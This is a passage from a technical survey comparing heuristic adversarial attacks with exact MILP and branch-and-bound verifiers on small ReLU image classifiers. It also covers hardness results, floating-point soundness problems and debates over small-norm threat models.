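The main alternative in 2017 came from research on checking software. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, into a solver that combines arithmetic with logical reasoning. Reluplex gives each neuron separate variables for its input and output, and allows them to be temporarily inconsistent with the ReLU function. It repairs any violated linear constraints, then one inconsistent ReLU, and repeats the process because that repair may violate other constraints. If it has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU on and one with it off. Katz and colleagues applied it to prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs. Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, while Gurobi with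 a basic encoding solved three and reached the four-hour limit on the rest.

Tjeng and colleagues also used Gurobi, but with their tighter encoding, and found minimum L∞ distortions on small MNIST networks 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. The comparison is approximate because the Reluplex times came from another group's tests. Still, the speedup suggests that Gurobi's earlier failures were due more to the encoding than to MILP itself.

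Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex, like mixed-integer programming, is a form of branch and bound, but with a looser relaxation that replaces the sloping upper line of the triangle with the flat limit y ≤ u. In the one-pixel example at a budget of 0.15, this lowers the bound on the margin from 0.067 to −0.1, so the solver would have to search further. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds a framework around Reluplex for convolutional networks.

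Most current verifiers also split on ReLUs, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), and combine this with fast methods for passing bounds through the network. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) names αβ-CROWN and Marabou as leading tools of this type. To compute their bounds, such methods keep the sloping upper line of the triangle but replace its two lower sides with a single line, y ≥ αs, and adjust α between 0 and 1 to get the best result (*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, 2026).

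In the one-pixel example at a budget of 0.15, α matters only for the first ReLU, because the margin falls as the second ReLU's output rises. With α = 0 the lower bound on the margin is 0.05, and with α = 1 it is −0.35. The best choice is α = 1/6, which gives 0.067, the same bound as the linear program.

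## How close heuristic attacks come to the exact optimum

Researchers can measure how far a heuristic attack falls short of the optimum by running it and an exact solver on the same network and images. If the attack seeks the smallest perturbation, the shortfall is the difference between the size of the perturbation it finds and the minimum distortion. If the attack has a fixed budget, the shortfall is the number of images on which it fails even though an adversarial example exists within the budget.

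A small gap in distance can cause a large error in robust accuracy. If an attack always returns a distance 4% above the minimum and the budget is 0.1, it misses the images whose minimum distortion lies between about 0.096 and 0.1. That is about 2% of the images if the minimum distortions are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, but 20% if training has pushed a fifth of the images into that band.

### Carlini-Wagner against a proved minimum

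In 2017, Carlini and colleagues tested 90 targeted attacks, one for each of the nine wrong digits on each of ten MNIST images. Their network had fewer than 100 neurons, with 24 in each hidden layer, but was 97% accurate. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on each case and then used the exact solver Reluplex to search for a closer adversarial example, measuring distance under both L∞ and L1. They repeated this on a second network of the same design, trained on adversarial images generated with PGD.

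| Network and norm | Cases solved | Mean distance, Carlini-Wagner | Mean distance, proved minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the improvements in individual cases, so it differs from the change in the mean distances. Carlini and colleagues disregard the third row because Reluplex solved so few of the cases in that row. They take the other results as support for the conjecture that first-order attacks are "universal".

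On the ordinary network under L∞, the mean Carlini-Wagner distance was 0.042 for the cases Reluplex solved but 0.063 for all 90, so Reluplex tended to finish when an adversarial example was close by. For the unsolved cases, the gap between the Carlini-Wagner distance and the exact optimum is unknown.

In many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found. A large error for one target class usually came with large errors for others. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the solver improved on the attack by 21% to 47%. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. When the researchers first moved the image slightly towards the known optimum, gradient descent reached it. Random first steps did not help much, so more restarts would probably not have fixed these cases.

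The same data prove that adversarial training can work. Reluplex solved 35 of the L∞ cases on both networks, and adversarial training raised the mean minimum distortion in these cases from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these are true minimums, the increase cannot come from the attack getting stuck more often. However, in seven of the 35 cases the minimum distortion fell, by 12.8% on average.

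### How errors vary between images and networks

*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) reports a similar comparison under L2. Croce and Hein used the first 50 MNIST test images and two networks, one with a single hidden layer of 50 units and one with hidden layers of 50 and 15 units. They computed the true minimum distance with their own implementation of the mixed-integer method from Tjeng and colleagues. The table gives each attack's distance divided by that minimum.

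| Attack | One hidden layer, mean | One hidden layer, worst | Two hidden layers, mean | Two hidden layers, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.12 | 1.61 | 1.14 | 1.60 |
| L-BFGS | 1.27 | 2.29 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| Linear-region attack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Of the three older attacks, Carlini-Wagner did best on one network and L-BFGS on the other. Even these best results came close to the minimum on only about 70% of the images. The gap was significant on the other 30%, and large on a few.

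Croce and Hein developed the linear-region attack, which uses the fact that finding the nearest adversarial example is a convex problem within any one of the network's linear regions. The attack starts from DeepFool's result, picks random points near the best example so far, solves the convex problem in the region containing each point and keeps any improvement. Checking every region would make the search exact, but the attack checks at most about 1,500.

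The attack found the true minimum for all 50 images on both networks. It took about two seconds per image on one network and less than half a second on the other, while the exact solver took more than 1,000 seconds. The solver was still needed to confirm that the attack's answers were optimal.

### What PGD misses at a fixed budget

Tjeng and colleagues compared their solver with PGD on whole test sets. The table shows four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained to be provably robust at the L∞ budget shown. The solver settled every test image for all four, so its error rates are exact. The last column is calculated from the others and covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

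| Budget | Error, no attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a budget of 0.1, the robust accuracy measured with PGD was only 0.27 points too high, mainly because few images were vulnerable. At 0.4, it was 60.8%, while the true figure was 51.0%. The solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded, as expected of an exact method.

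PGD missed adversarial examples far more often when an image's minimum distortion was close to the budget. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to PGD's starting point, since the attack succeeds only if following the gradient from there leads to an adversarial example. If the nearest adversarial example is well inside the budget, there are usually many others around it that PGD can reach from many starting points, but if it is only just inside, the adversarial part of the permitted region may be so small that few starting points lead to it.

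For example, the one-pixel network from the previous section has a minimum distortion of 0.2, and PGD succeeds only from starting values below 0.4. A random start succeeds 40% of the time with a budget of 0.5, 33% with a budget of 0.3, and about 25% when the budget is barely above 0.2. If five such pixels in an image all had to start on the correct side, the chances would be about 1%, 0.4% and 0.1% for the same three budgets.

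With more steps and restarts, PGD would probably have found some of the missed examples, as it did on the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues. Tjeng and colleagues call their PGD a strong attack but do not give the number of steps or restarts alongside these results, and they used only one random start when they studied how success depends on minimum distortion. The 43% therefore applies to one PGD set-up, and a modern combination of attacks such as AutoAttack might miss far fewer examples.

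### Pooling several attacks

Different attacks fail on different images, so taking the closest adversarial example that any attack finds for each image should reduce the error. Marro and Lombardi tested this on a much larger scale than the earlier studies of distance. They trained three small architectures in three ways on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, for nine networks per data set. They pooled FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, Brendel and colleagues' gradient-based boundary attack, and uniform random noise. For each image, they compared the distance to the closest adversarial example from the pool with the minimum L∞ distance from MIPVerify, the solver that Tjeng and colleagues released.

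They ran the pool with slow settings, chosen for accuracy, and again with faster ones. The figures are averages over the nine networks.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 2,241 | 2,269 |
| Excess over the minimum, slow settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Excess over the minimum, fast settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| R², slow settings | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| R², fast settings | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Distance within 1/255 of the minimum, slow settings | 79.8% | 98.4% |
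| Cases left out because the solver did not finish its proof | 11.95% | 16.30% |

R² measures how well a straight line predicts the true distances from the pool's distances, where 1 is a perfect prediction. An attack that always overshot by exactly 10% would have an R² of 1, because dividing its distances by 1.1 would give the true ones. With an R² of 0.99, the typical error left after such a correction is about a tenth of the spread in the true distances.

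The fast settings were nearly as good as the slow ones on MNIST and slightly better on CIFAR-10. The choice of attacks mattered more than the settings. BIM, Carlini-Wagner and the boundary attack together gave an R² of 0.988 on MNIST with the slow settings. Removing FGSM and random noise from the full pool made almost no difference.

The fast attacks took about eight hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The full process, which included the exact solver, the slow attacks and test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster. These figures show why few researchers compute exact distances for thousands of images, although they don't compare attack and solver directly.

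The averages omit the cases that the solver could not finish, and attacks may do worst on these. If the pool's distances were 20% too large on the missing MNIST cases, the overall excess would be about 6% instead of 4%. The networks were also small, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. With ordinary training, they were 90% to 96% accurate on MNIST but only 48% to 56% on CIFAR-10, where good networks exceed 99%.

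Marro and Lombardi released all the adversarial examples, both exact and heuristic, as a data set called UG100. Anyone with a new attack can run it on the same networks and measure how far its results are from the proved minimum without repeating the cluster computation. Researchers can also use the data to study what the images with large errors have in common.

### Larger networks, where the minimum is unknown

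On larger networks, researchers can only compare heuristic attacks with one another. If a new attack finds a closer adversarial example, the older attack overestimated the minimum distance by at least the difference, but both may still be far from the minimum.

Croce and Hein also tried the linear-region attack on 18 networks with up to 10,240 hidden units. Its average distance was 1.3% to 9.0% smaller than Carlini-Wagner's on 16 of them. But on one MNIST image, Carlini-Wagner found an adversarial example at only 27% of the linear-region attack's distance. The linear-region attack had found the optimum for all 50 images on tiny networks but missed it by a factor of almost four on this larger one, which is a reason for caution about all the small-network results.

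Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, rewrote the attack for graphics processors, made it more than 1,000 times faster and ran it on networks with up to 2.9 million units. One was the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against L∞ attacks but not L2 attacks. The table shows its accuracy on 500 images under L2 attacks.

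| L2 budget | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Linear-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.8% | 88.8% | 87.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 93.2% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 91.8% | 64.4% | 53.6% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 90.4% | 53.8% | 24.8% | 0.4% |

At a budget of 2.0, PGD with 10,000 restarts failed to find adversarial examples for more than half of the images, although the network actually resisted attack on at most 3.2%. The likely cause is the brightness thresholds in the network's first layer, which give a gradient attack no slope to follow. Square Attack exposed the same weakness.

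The gap was much smaller elsewhere. On the CIFAR-10 networks trained normally or on PGD images, the linear-region attack was never more than 1.4 points worse than the best rival, and seldom much better. On the network with 2.9 million units, the linear-region attack and PGD with 1,000 restarts differed by at most a point at nine of ten budgets. On an MNIST network trained against L2 attacks, PGD beat the linear-region attack by five points at one budget. The linear-region attack also took 150 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 55 for Carlini-Wagner and less than a minute for DeepFool.

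### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues compared many more attacks in AttackBench, which covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, the benchmark's "optimality" score uses the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found in place of the true minimum.

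The score comes from the curve of robust accuracy against budget. Let ε₀ be the budget at which the combined best results fool the network on every image. For images that the network originally classifies correctly, the score works out as

Σ max(ε₀ − d, 0) / Σ (ε₀ − d*),

where d is the attack's distance for an image and d* is the best known distance. Suppose the best known distances for three images are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so ε₀ is 0.4. An attack that returns 0.1, 0.25 and 0.6 scores (0.3 + 0.15 + 0) / (0.3 + 0.2 + 0), or 90%. Its large error on the third image costs nothing, because the curve stops at 0.4. The score therefore says little about errors on the most robust images.

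Under L∞, the best attack was the targeted version of APGD, which scored 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD tied for best at 92.9%. No attack scored 100%, so each missed closer examples that some other attack found. The scores compare the attacks with one another rather than with a proved minimum, so they don't reflect adversarial examples that every attack missed.

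An attack's implementation can matter more than the choice of attack. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in the ART library, where a default of five restarts used up the permitted passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. Under L2 on ImageNet, one version of APGD scored 95.9% and another, with a different loss function, scored 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. A poor implementation can therefore lose far more than the 2% to 5% that separated a good pool of attacks from the exact minimum on small networks.

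### Combining attacks with exact search

A heuristic attack and an exact solver can also work together. Carlini and colleagues started Reluplex from the result of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which reduced the range of distances Reluplex had to search. The verifier in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) runs MI-FGSM repeatedly with various settings to look for adversarial examples, and uses branch and bound to prove robustness.

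Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, went further and built an attack, BaB-Attack, around the solver's own method. It searches over the on/off states of the ReLUs instead of over pixel values:

1. Run PGD from many random starts and keep the near misses, the images with the lowest margins that are still positive.
2. Split the problem on several ReLUs at once, and compute a lower bound on the margin in each part. Discard every part with a positive bound.
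3. Pick a limited number of the remaining parts, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and split them again.
4. At the same time, give a MILP solver small pieces of the problem. One way is to take a near miss, fix most ReLUs in the state they have for that image, and let the solver search over the rest.

A verifier usually splits the part of the search space with the worst bound first. This produces a wide, shallow search, which suits a proof because a proof has to cover the whole space. An attack needs only one adversarial example, so BaB-Attack quickly goes deep into a few promising parts. It ignores the other parts, so in practice its failure to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists.

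Zhang and colleagues report that BaB-Attack was about ten times faster than giving the whole problem to a MILP solver and succeeded more often. They aimed it at the cases that other methods leave open, which Zhang defines in the slides *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* as images that no verifier can certify and that survive both AutoAttack and 1,000-step PGD with 500 restarts. BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for some of them, so even a thorough gradient search can miss examples on networks small enough for verifiers to handle. The attack is now part of the verifier αβ-CROWN.

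### Whether a small average error is enough

For many purposes, a heuristic attack is accurate enough if it overestimates the minimum distortion by a consistent proportion. On the 35 cases that Reluplex solved for both networks, adversarial training raised the minimum distortion by a factor of 4.3 as estimated with Carlini-Wagner, and by a proved factor of 4.2. The two estimates were close because the attack overshot by a similar proportion on both networks, so the errors nearly cancelled in the ratio. Exact distances take thousands of times as much computation and add little for a researcher who wants to rank attacks or compare ordinary networks.

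Marro and Lombardi further argue that checking whether an image is robust requires only its distance to the decision boundary, not the nearest adversarial example, so a predictable overestimate is almost as useful as the exact value. They propose a defence called Counter-Attack, which runs an attack on every input and flags the input if the attack finds a different label within a distance ε. An exact attack is guaranteed to flag any image that someone has moved by at most ε to change its label, because the original image, which has a different label, is within ε of the altered one. A heuristic attack also flags an input only when there is a different label within ε, but it may miss some altered images.

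An attacker chooses which images to submit, so a pool of attacks that is 4% off on average offers little protection if the attacker can look for the images on which it is 40% off. Correcting for the average error does not fix these cases. In Croce and Hein's test on the network with one hidden layer, dividing every Carlini-Wagner distance by the mean ratio of 1.03 would still leave the worst one about 42% too large.

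The errors also do not always cancel when two networks are compared. At an L2 budget of 2.0, PGD with 10,000 restarts left the L∞-trained MNIST network with 53.6% accuracy and an ordinary one with 2.8%. The linear-region attack reduced these to 3.2% and 0.2%, so PGD had greatly exaggerated the difference, even though nobody had designed the L∞-trained network to mislead gradient attacks. For a defence that does hide its gradient, the error measured on ordinary networks can't be used to estimate the attack's error, and Marro and Lombardi warn that their results may not carry over to other defended models.

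Tjeng and colleagues describe how someone could build a network that looks robust under PGD but remains vulnerable. PGD tends to miss adversarial examples near the edge of the budget, so a designer could train the network to have as many as possible just inside that edge. An exact solver would still find these examples if it had time to finish, because its answer does not depend on a starting point or the gradient's direction.

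## Limits of exact methods

An exact solver is useful only if it finishes, and on large networks it usually runs out of time. Even when it finishes, its certificate applies only to an idealised network that computes with real numbers, and only to one image, one norm and one perturbation budget.

### Hardness in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking linear properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi showed that checking only whether an adversarial example exists within a budget is also NP-complete. Their proof uses the ability of ReLU networks to compute any logical formula, which means that a fast way to find adversarial examples would also be a fast way to solve 3SAT.

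A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. No known method does this quickly in all cases. One way to turn a formula into a network is to give the image one pixel per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and compute the margin as follows:

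1. For each clause, add a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "a or b or not c" this is ReLU(c − a − b), which equals 1 only when c is 1 and the other two are 0.
2. For each pixel x, compute x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is its distance from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. This penalises grey pixels.
3. Add up all these values and subtract 0.5.

The attacker starts from an image in which every pixel is 0.5 and has an L∞ budget of 0.5, so each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1. The starting image has a margin of at least 1 when the formula has three or more variables. If some true/false assignment satisfies the formula, the corresponding black and white image has a margin of −0.5 and is an adversarial example. If no assignment satisfies it, rounding any image to black and white makes some clause false. Grey pixels can lower that clause's output, but they add at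 least as much in penalties, so the margin never falls below 0.5. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied, and the network needs only one ReLU per clause and one per variable.

An adversarial example is easy to check, but proving that none exists is coNP-complete. Mathematicians doubt that there is always a proof short enough to check quickly for problems of this kind. A branch-and-bound proof consists of the whole search tree, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

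Finding weights that make a network robust is harder still. An attacker looks for one image that fools the network, while a trainer looks for weights with which every permitted image keeps its label. Marro and Lombardi prove that the trainer's problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even for a single training image. Σ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that an NP search could solve if it could also get the answer to any NP problem in one step. If this class is strictly harder than NP, as most researchers believe, robust training would stay hard in some cases even if exact attacks were instant. The theorem allows restrictions on which weights are valid. Without such restrictions, the problem would be trivial, because a network that ignores its input is perfectly robust.

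Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attacks keep defeating defences. They acknowledge that the theorems concern the worst case, but point out that in logic, problems like the trainer's are also much harder in practice than problems like the attacker's. The history of broken defences only weakly supports their suggestion, since many of those defences failed simply because their designers had tested them with attacks that could not follow the gradient.

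The asymmetry can also favour the defender. Running Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack defence with an exact attack is NP-hard, but evading it with a perturbation larger than its ε is Σ₂ᴾ-hard.

### What determines the solving time

Trained networks are seldom as hard to verify as networks built to encode formulas. The table gives per-image averages for six networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested. "Certified training" lowers a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The perturbation budget was 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

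| Network | ReLUs | Possibly unstable ReLUs | Wrong labels ruled out early, of 9 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers, PGD training | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, certified training | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
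| MNIST, large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified training | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 s |

The largest network took far less time than two smaller ones, the PGD-trained network with 4,804 ReLUs and the network with only 500. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one trained on PGD images had 4.5 times as many possibly unstable ReLUs and took 39 times as long.

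Solving time depends on both the number of unstable ReLUs and the number of wrong labels the solver can rule out before the main search. The residual network had the most unstable ReLUs but was still fairly fast. The solver could rule out about seven of the nine wrong labels early for that network, but none for the slowest one. The residual network was not accurate, though, so its speed may not be typical.

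The budget also affects solving time. For the small convolutional network with certified training, the number of unstable ReLUs rises sharply once the budget passes about 0.102, just above the 0.1 the network was trained for. A solver that is fast at the intended budget may therefore slow down at a slightly larger one.

Designers can make a network easier to verify. In the 500-ReLU network, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero. The mean time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the share of images that reached the time limit fell from 16% to 3%. The test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. Removing 90% of the first layer's weights cut the mean time to 22 seconds, but raised the test error to 4.93% and made the network easier to attack. Tjeng and colleagues also suggest rewarding stable ReLUs during training. Neither method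 helps someone who has to verify an existing network without changing it.

### Incomplete verifiers and GPU search

An incomplete verifier saves time by replacing the set of outputs that the permitted images can produce with a larger, simpler set. If the margin is positive throughout the larger set, the verifier certifies the image. If the margin is negative somewhere, that value may come from a permitted image or only from the approximation, so the image remains undecided. A complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some images undecided, but it will settle more of them if given more time.

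The verifier α,β-CROWN combines the two approaches. It starts with a bound on the margin that is quick to compute, and splits the problem on individual ReLUs only if that bound doesn't show whether the image is robust. For each part, it passes linear bounds through the layers instead of solving a linear program. This mostly requires matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many parts at once. The α in the name refers to the adjustable slopes described earlier, and the β to multipliers that account for the splits.

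For example, suppose the margin is at least x + 0.2, where x is a ReLU's input and lies between −1 and 1. Without the split, the lower bound is −0.8, which is too low to certify that the margin is positive. In the half where the ReLU is on, x is at least 0, so subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression, and its minimum is still a valid lower bound for that half. With β = 1, the expression is 0.2 for every x, which certifies the half without solving a linear program.

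In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) credit α,β-CROWN with state-of-the-art results in VNN-COMP, a competition that runs verifiers on shared problems. Their system tries a quick attack first and computes bounds only if the attack fails. On MNIST this reduced the average time from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds, because the attack settled 40% of the images. They also applied the system to a model with 105.8 million parameters that plans the transport of aircraft parts for Airbus. It certified four of ten planning problems and found counterexamples for the other six, in an average of 2.6 seconds.

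This is weak evidence that verification works at that scale, because it rests on only ten problems and some of the project's other results look wrong. One MNIST network was reportedly certified on 18% of images at a perturbation budget of 0.01 but on 78% at 0.08. A certificate for one budget also covers every smaller budget, so the certified share should never rise as the budget grows.

Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a thousand times as many as the Airbus model. They also multiply computed values together and use smooth functions, so they are not piecewise linear and the standard MILP encoding cannot represent them exactly. As described earlier, prompts have no natural budget. Exact verification is therefore still very far from handling such models.

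### New formulations and new hardware

Some researchers are trying to speed up the exact search itself. *FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite MILP formulations. It runs each version through the solver Gurobi, keeps the fastest ones and gives the language model the solver's statistics, such as how loose the relaxation was, to guide the next round of rewrites.

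One of their tests was to find the minimum L1 distortion for networks with 40 inputs and 160 hidden neurons. The rewritten formulation reduced the average time from 69.5 to 21.4 seconds and solved 86 of 100 cases within ten minutes, compared with 71 for the original. Part of this gain comes from replacing the single number M that bounded each neuron with separate lower and upper bounds, as Tjeng and colleagues already did in 2017. Even on networks this small, 14 cases were still unsolved after ten minutes.

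*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the problem for Ising machines, special-purpose devices that look for the best setting of many two-valued variables. The machine generates an on/off pattern for the ReLUs, and an ordinary computer uses linear programming to check whether any permitted image produces it. If none does, the computer adds a constraint, called a cut, that rules out this pattern and others like it.

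The cuts rely on Helly's theorem, a result about when convex sets have a point in common. If a combination of ReLU states in one layer is impossible, given the states of the earlier layers, then the states of some group of at most n + 1 of those ReLUs are already impossible together, where n is the number of inputs. For a network with 4 inputs and 24 ReLUs, a cut in the first layer needs to involve at most five ReLUs, so it excludes at least 2¹⁹ patterns, or about 524,000. On this network the new cuts were 13 times faster than standard ones, though the test used Gurobi instead of the Ising machine. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, which raises the limit to 785 ReLUs. The MNIST networks that Li and colleagues used had only 96 hidden neurons, so the theorem doesn't guarantee smaller cuts for them.

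The Ising machine has not yet shown an advantage. On very small networks that classify iris flowers, it took 2 to 12 milliseconds, while Gurobi solved the ordinary MILP in about 1 millisecond or less.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

A MILP proof treats the weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0. Subtracting first, as in 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, gives the correct answer, 1.

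Rounding can affect the solver as well as the network. Solvers usually accept a binary variable that is not quite a whole number, such as 0.00001 instead of 0. If a neuron's upper bound u is 100,000, the condition y ≤ u·a then lets a neuron that should be off output as much as 1. This error could produce a false adversarial example, which anyone could detect by running the network. A numerical error that makes the solver miss a real adversarial example is more serious, because it leads to a false certificate and there is no equally simple check.

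Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, describe two earlier ways to exploit numerical errors in verification, both published in 2021. Zombori and colleagues designed attacks around the numerical errors of the MILP solver. Verifiers that only pass bounds through the network, and round them outwards, are not vulnerable to these attacks. Jia and Rinard exploited differences between the verifier's arithmetic and the network's. This second attack works only if the two use different precision.

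Szász and colleagues found a more general problem. Even a verifier that makes no errors and uses the same precision as the deployed program can prove a property of the real-number network that the program lacks. They built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order in which it adds numbers, and change their behavior accordingly.

A simple version of this trick uses the sum above. Let s be the network's value for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, and add 100 × (1 − s) to the logit of one class. In exact arithmetic s is 1, so the addition has no effect and every certificate is correct. On a computer that adds from left to right, s is 0 and the network assigns nearly every image to that class. Verifying the network in exact arithmetic does not reveal the problem, because s is 1 there. Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested gave wrong results on their networks.

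In an ordinary network the rounding differences are usually tiny, so a certificate will probably hold for the deployed program too unless the image's margin is close to zero. The danger is greatest when the person verifying a network does not trust whoever built it, which is also when a proof would be most valuable.

One solution is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit. Szász and colleagues mention this option because its rounding error can be bounded. Fixed-point addition also gives the same result in any order, as long as no total exceeds the largest number the format can store. When the order does affect the result, the verifier has to account for every order the computer might use, which they argue is much harder computationally.

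Heuristic attacks avoid the difficulty if they run on the deployed program itself. Any adversarial example they find is a real error of that program, though it may disappear on a computer that adds numbers in a different order.

### Whether small norms matter to real attackers

A certificate may be correct and still cover the wrong threat. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) looked for a real product or service that an attacker could exploit only with changes nobody would notice, and found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film it from a screen, because viewers don't mind the changes. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle.

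They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary images until the network gets one wrong. Many defences against small perturbations increase the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier.

Robustness under one norm may guarantee little against other attacks. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained resisted L∞ perturbations of 0.3 better than any other network at the time. Gilmer and colleagues let an attacker change the background freely while leaving the digit and the pixels around it alone. The digits were still easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tested drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which needed no access to the weights. Half of these attacks succeeded within six tries.

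Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with part of the argument in a separate passage of the same paper. He argues that the total number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and transfer them to other networks. FGSM images make up a tiny share of all possible images, but an attacker can reliably produce them. He also defends research on small perturbations as basic research that may later help with realistic threats.

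According to the paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small-norm perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. So far, the best defences under one norm have generally not worked against other kinds of attack.

A network that fails on the toy problem, where an attacker may make only small changes to an image, also fails against an attacker who may change anything except the image's content, because this stronger attacker can make the same small changes. Success on the toy problem is much less informative, because the stronger attacker has many other options.

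Exact methods can also handle threats that aren't defined by a norm. Tjeng and colleagues point out that their solver works with any set of images described by linear constraints, or a combination of several such sets, including some kinds of blur. The background attack qualifies because it fixes some pixels and lets the others range from 0 to 1. A solver could in principle certify an image against it, but such wide ranges would make many more ReLUs unstable and the search much slower. Nobody can yet write linear constraints for some other threats, such as the set of all pictures that still show the same person.
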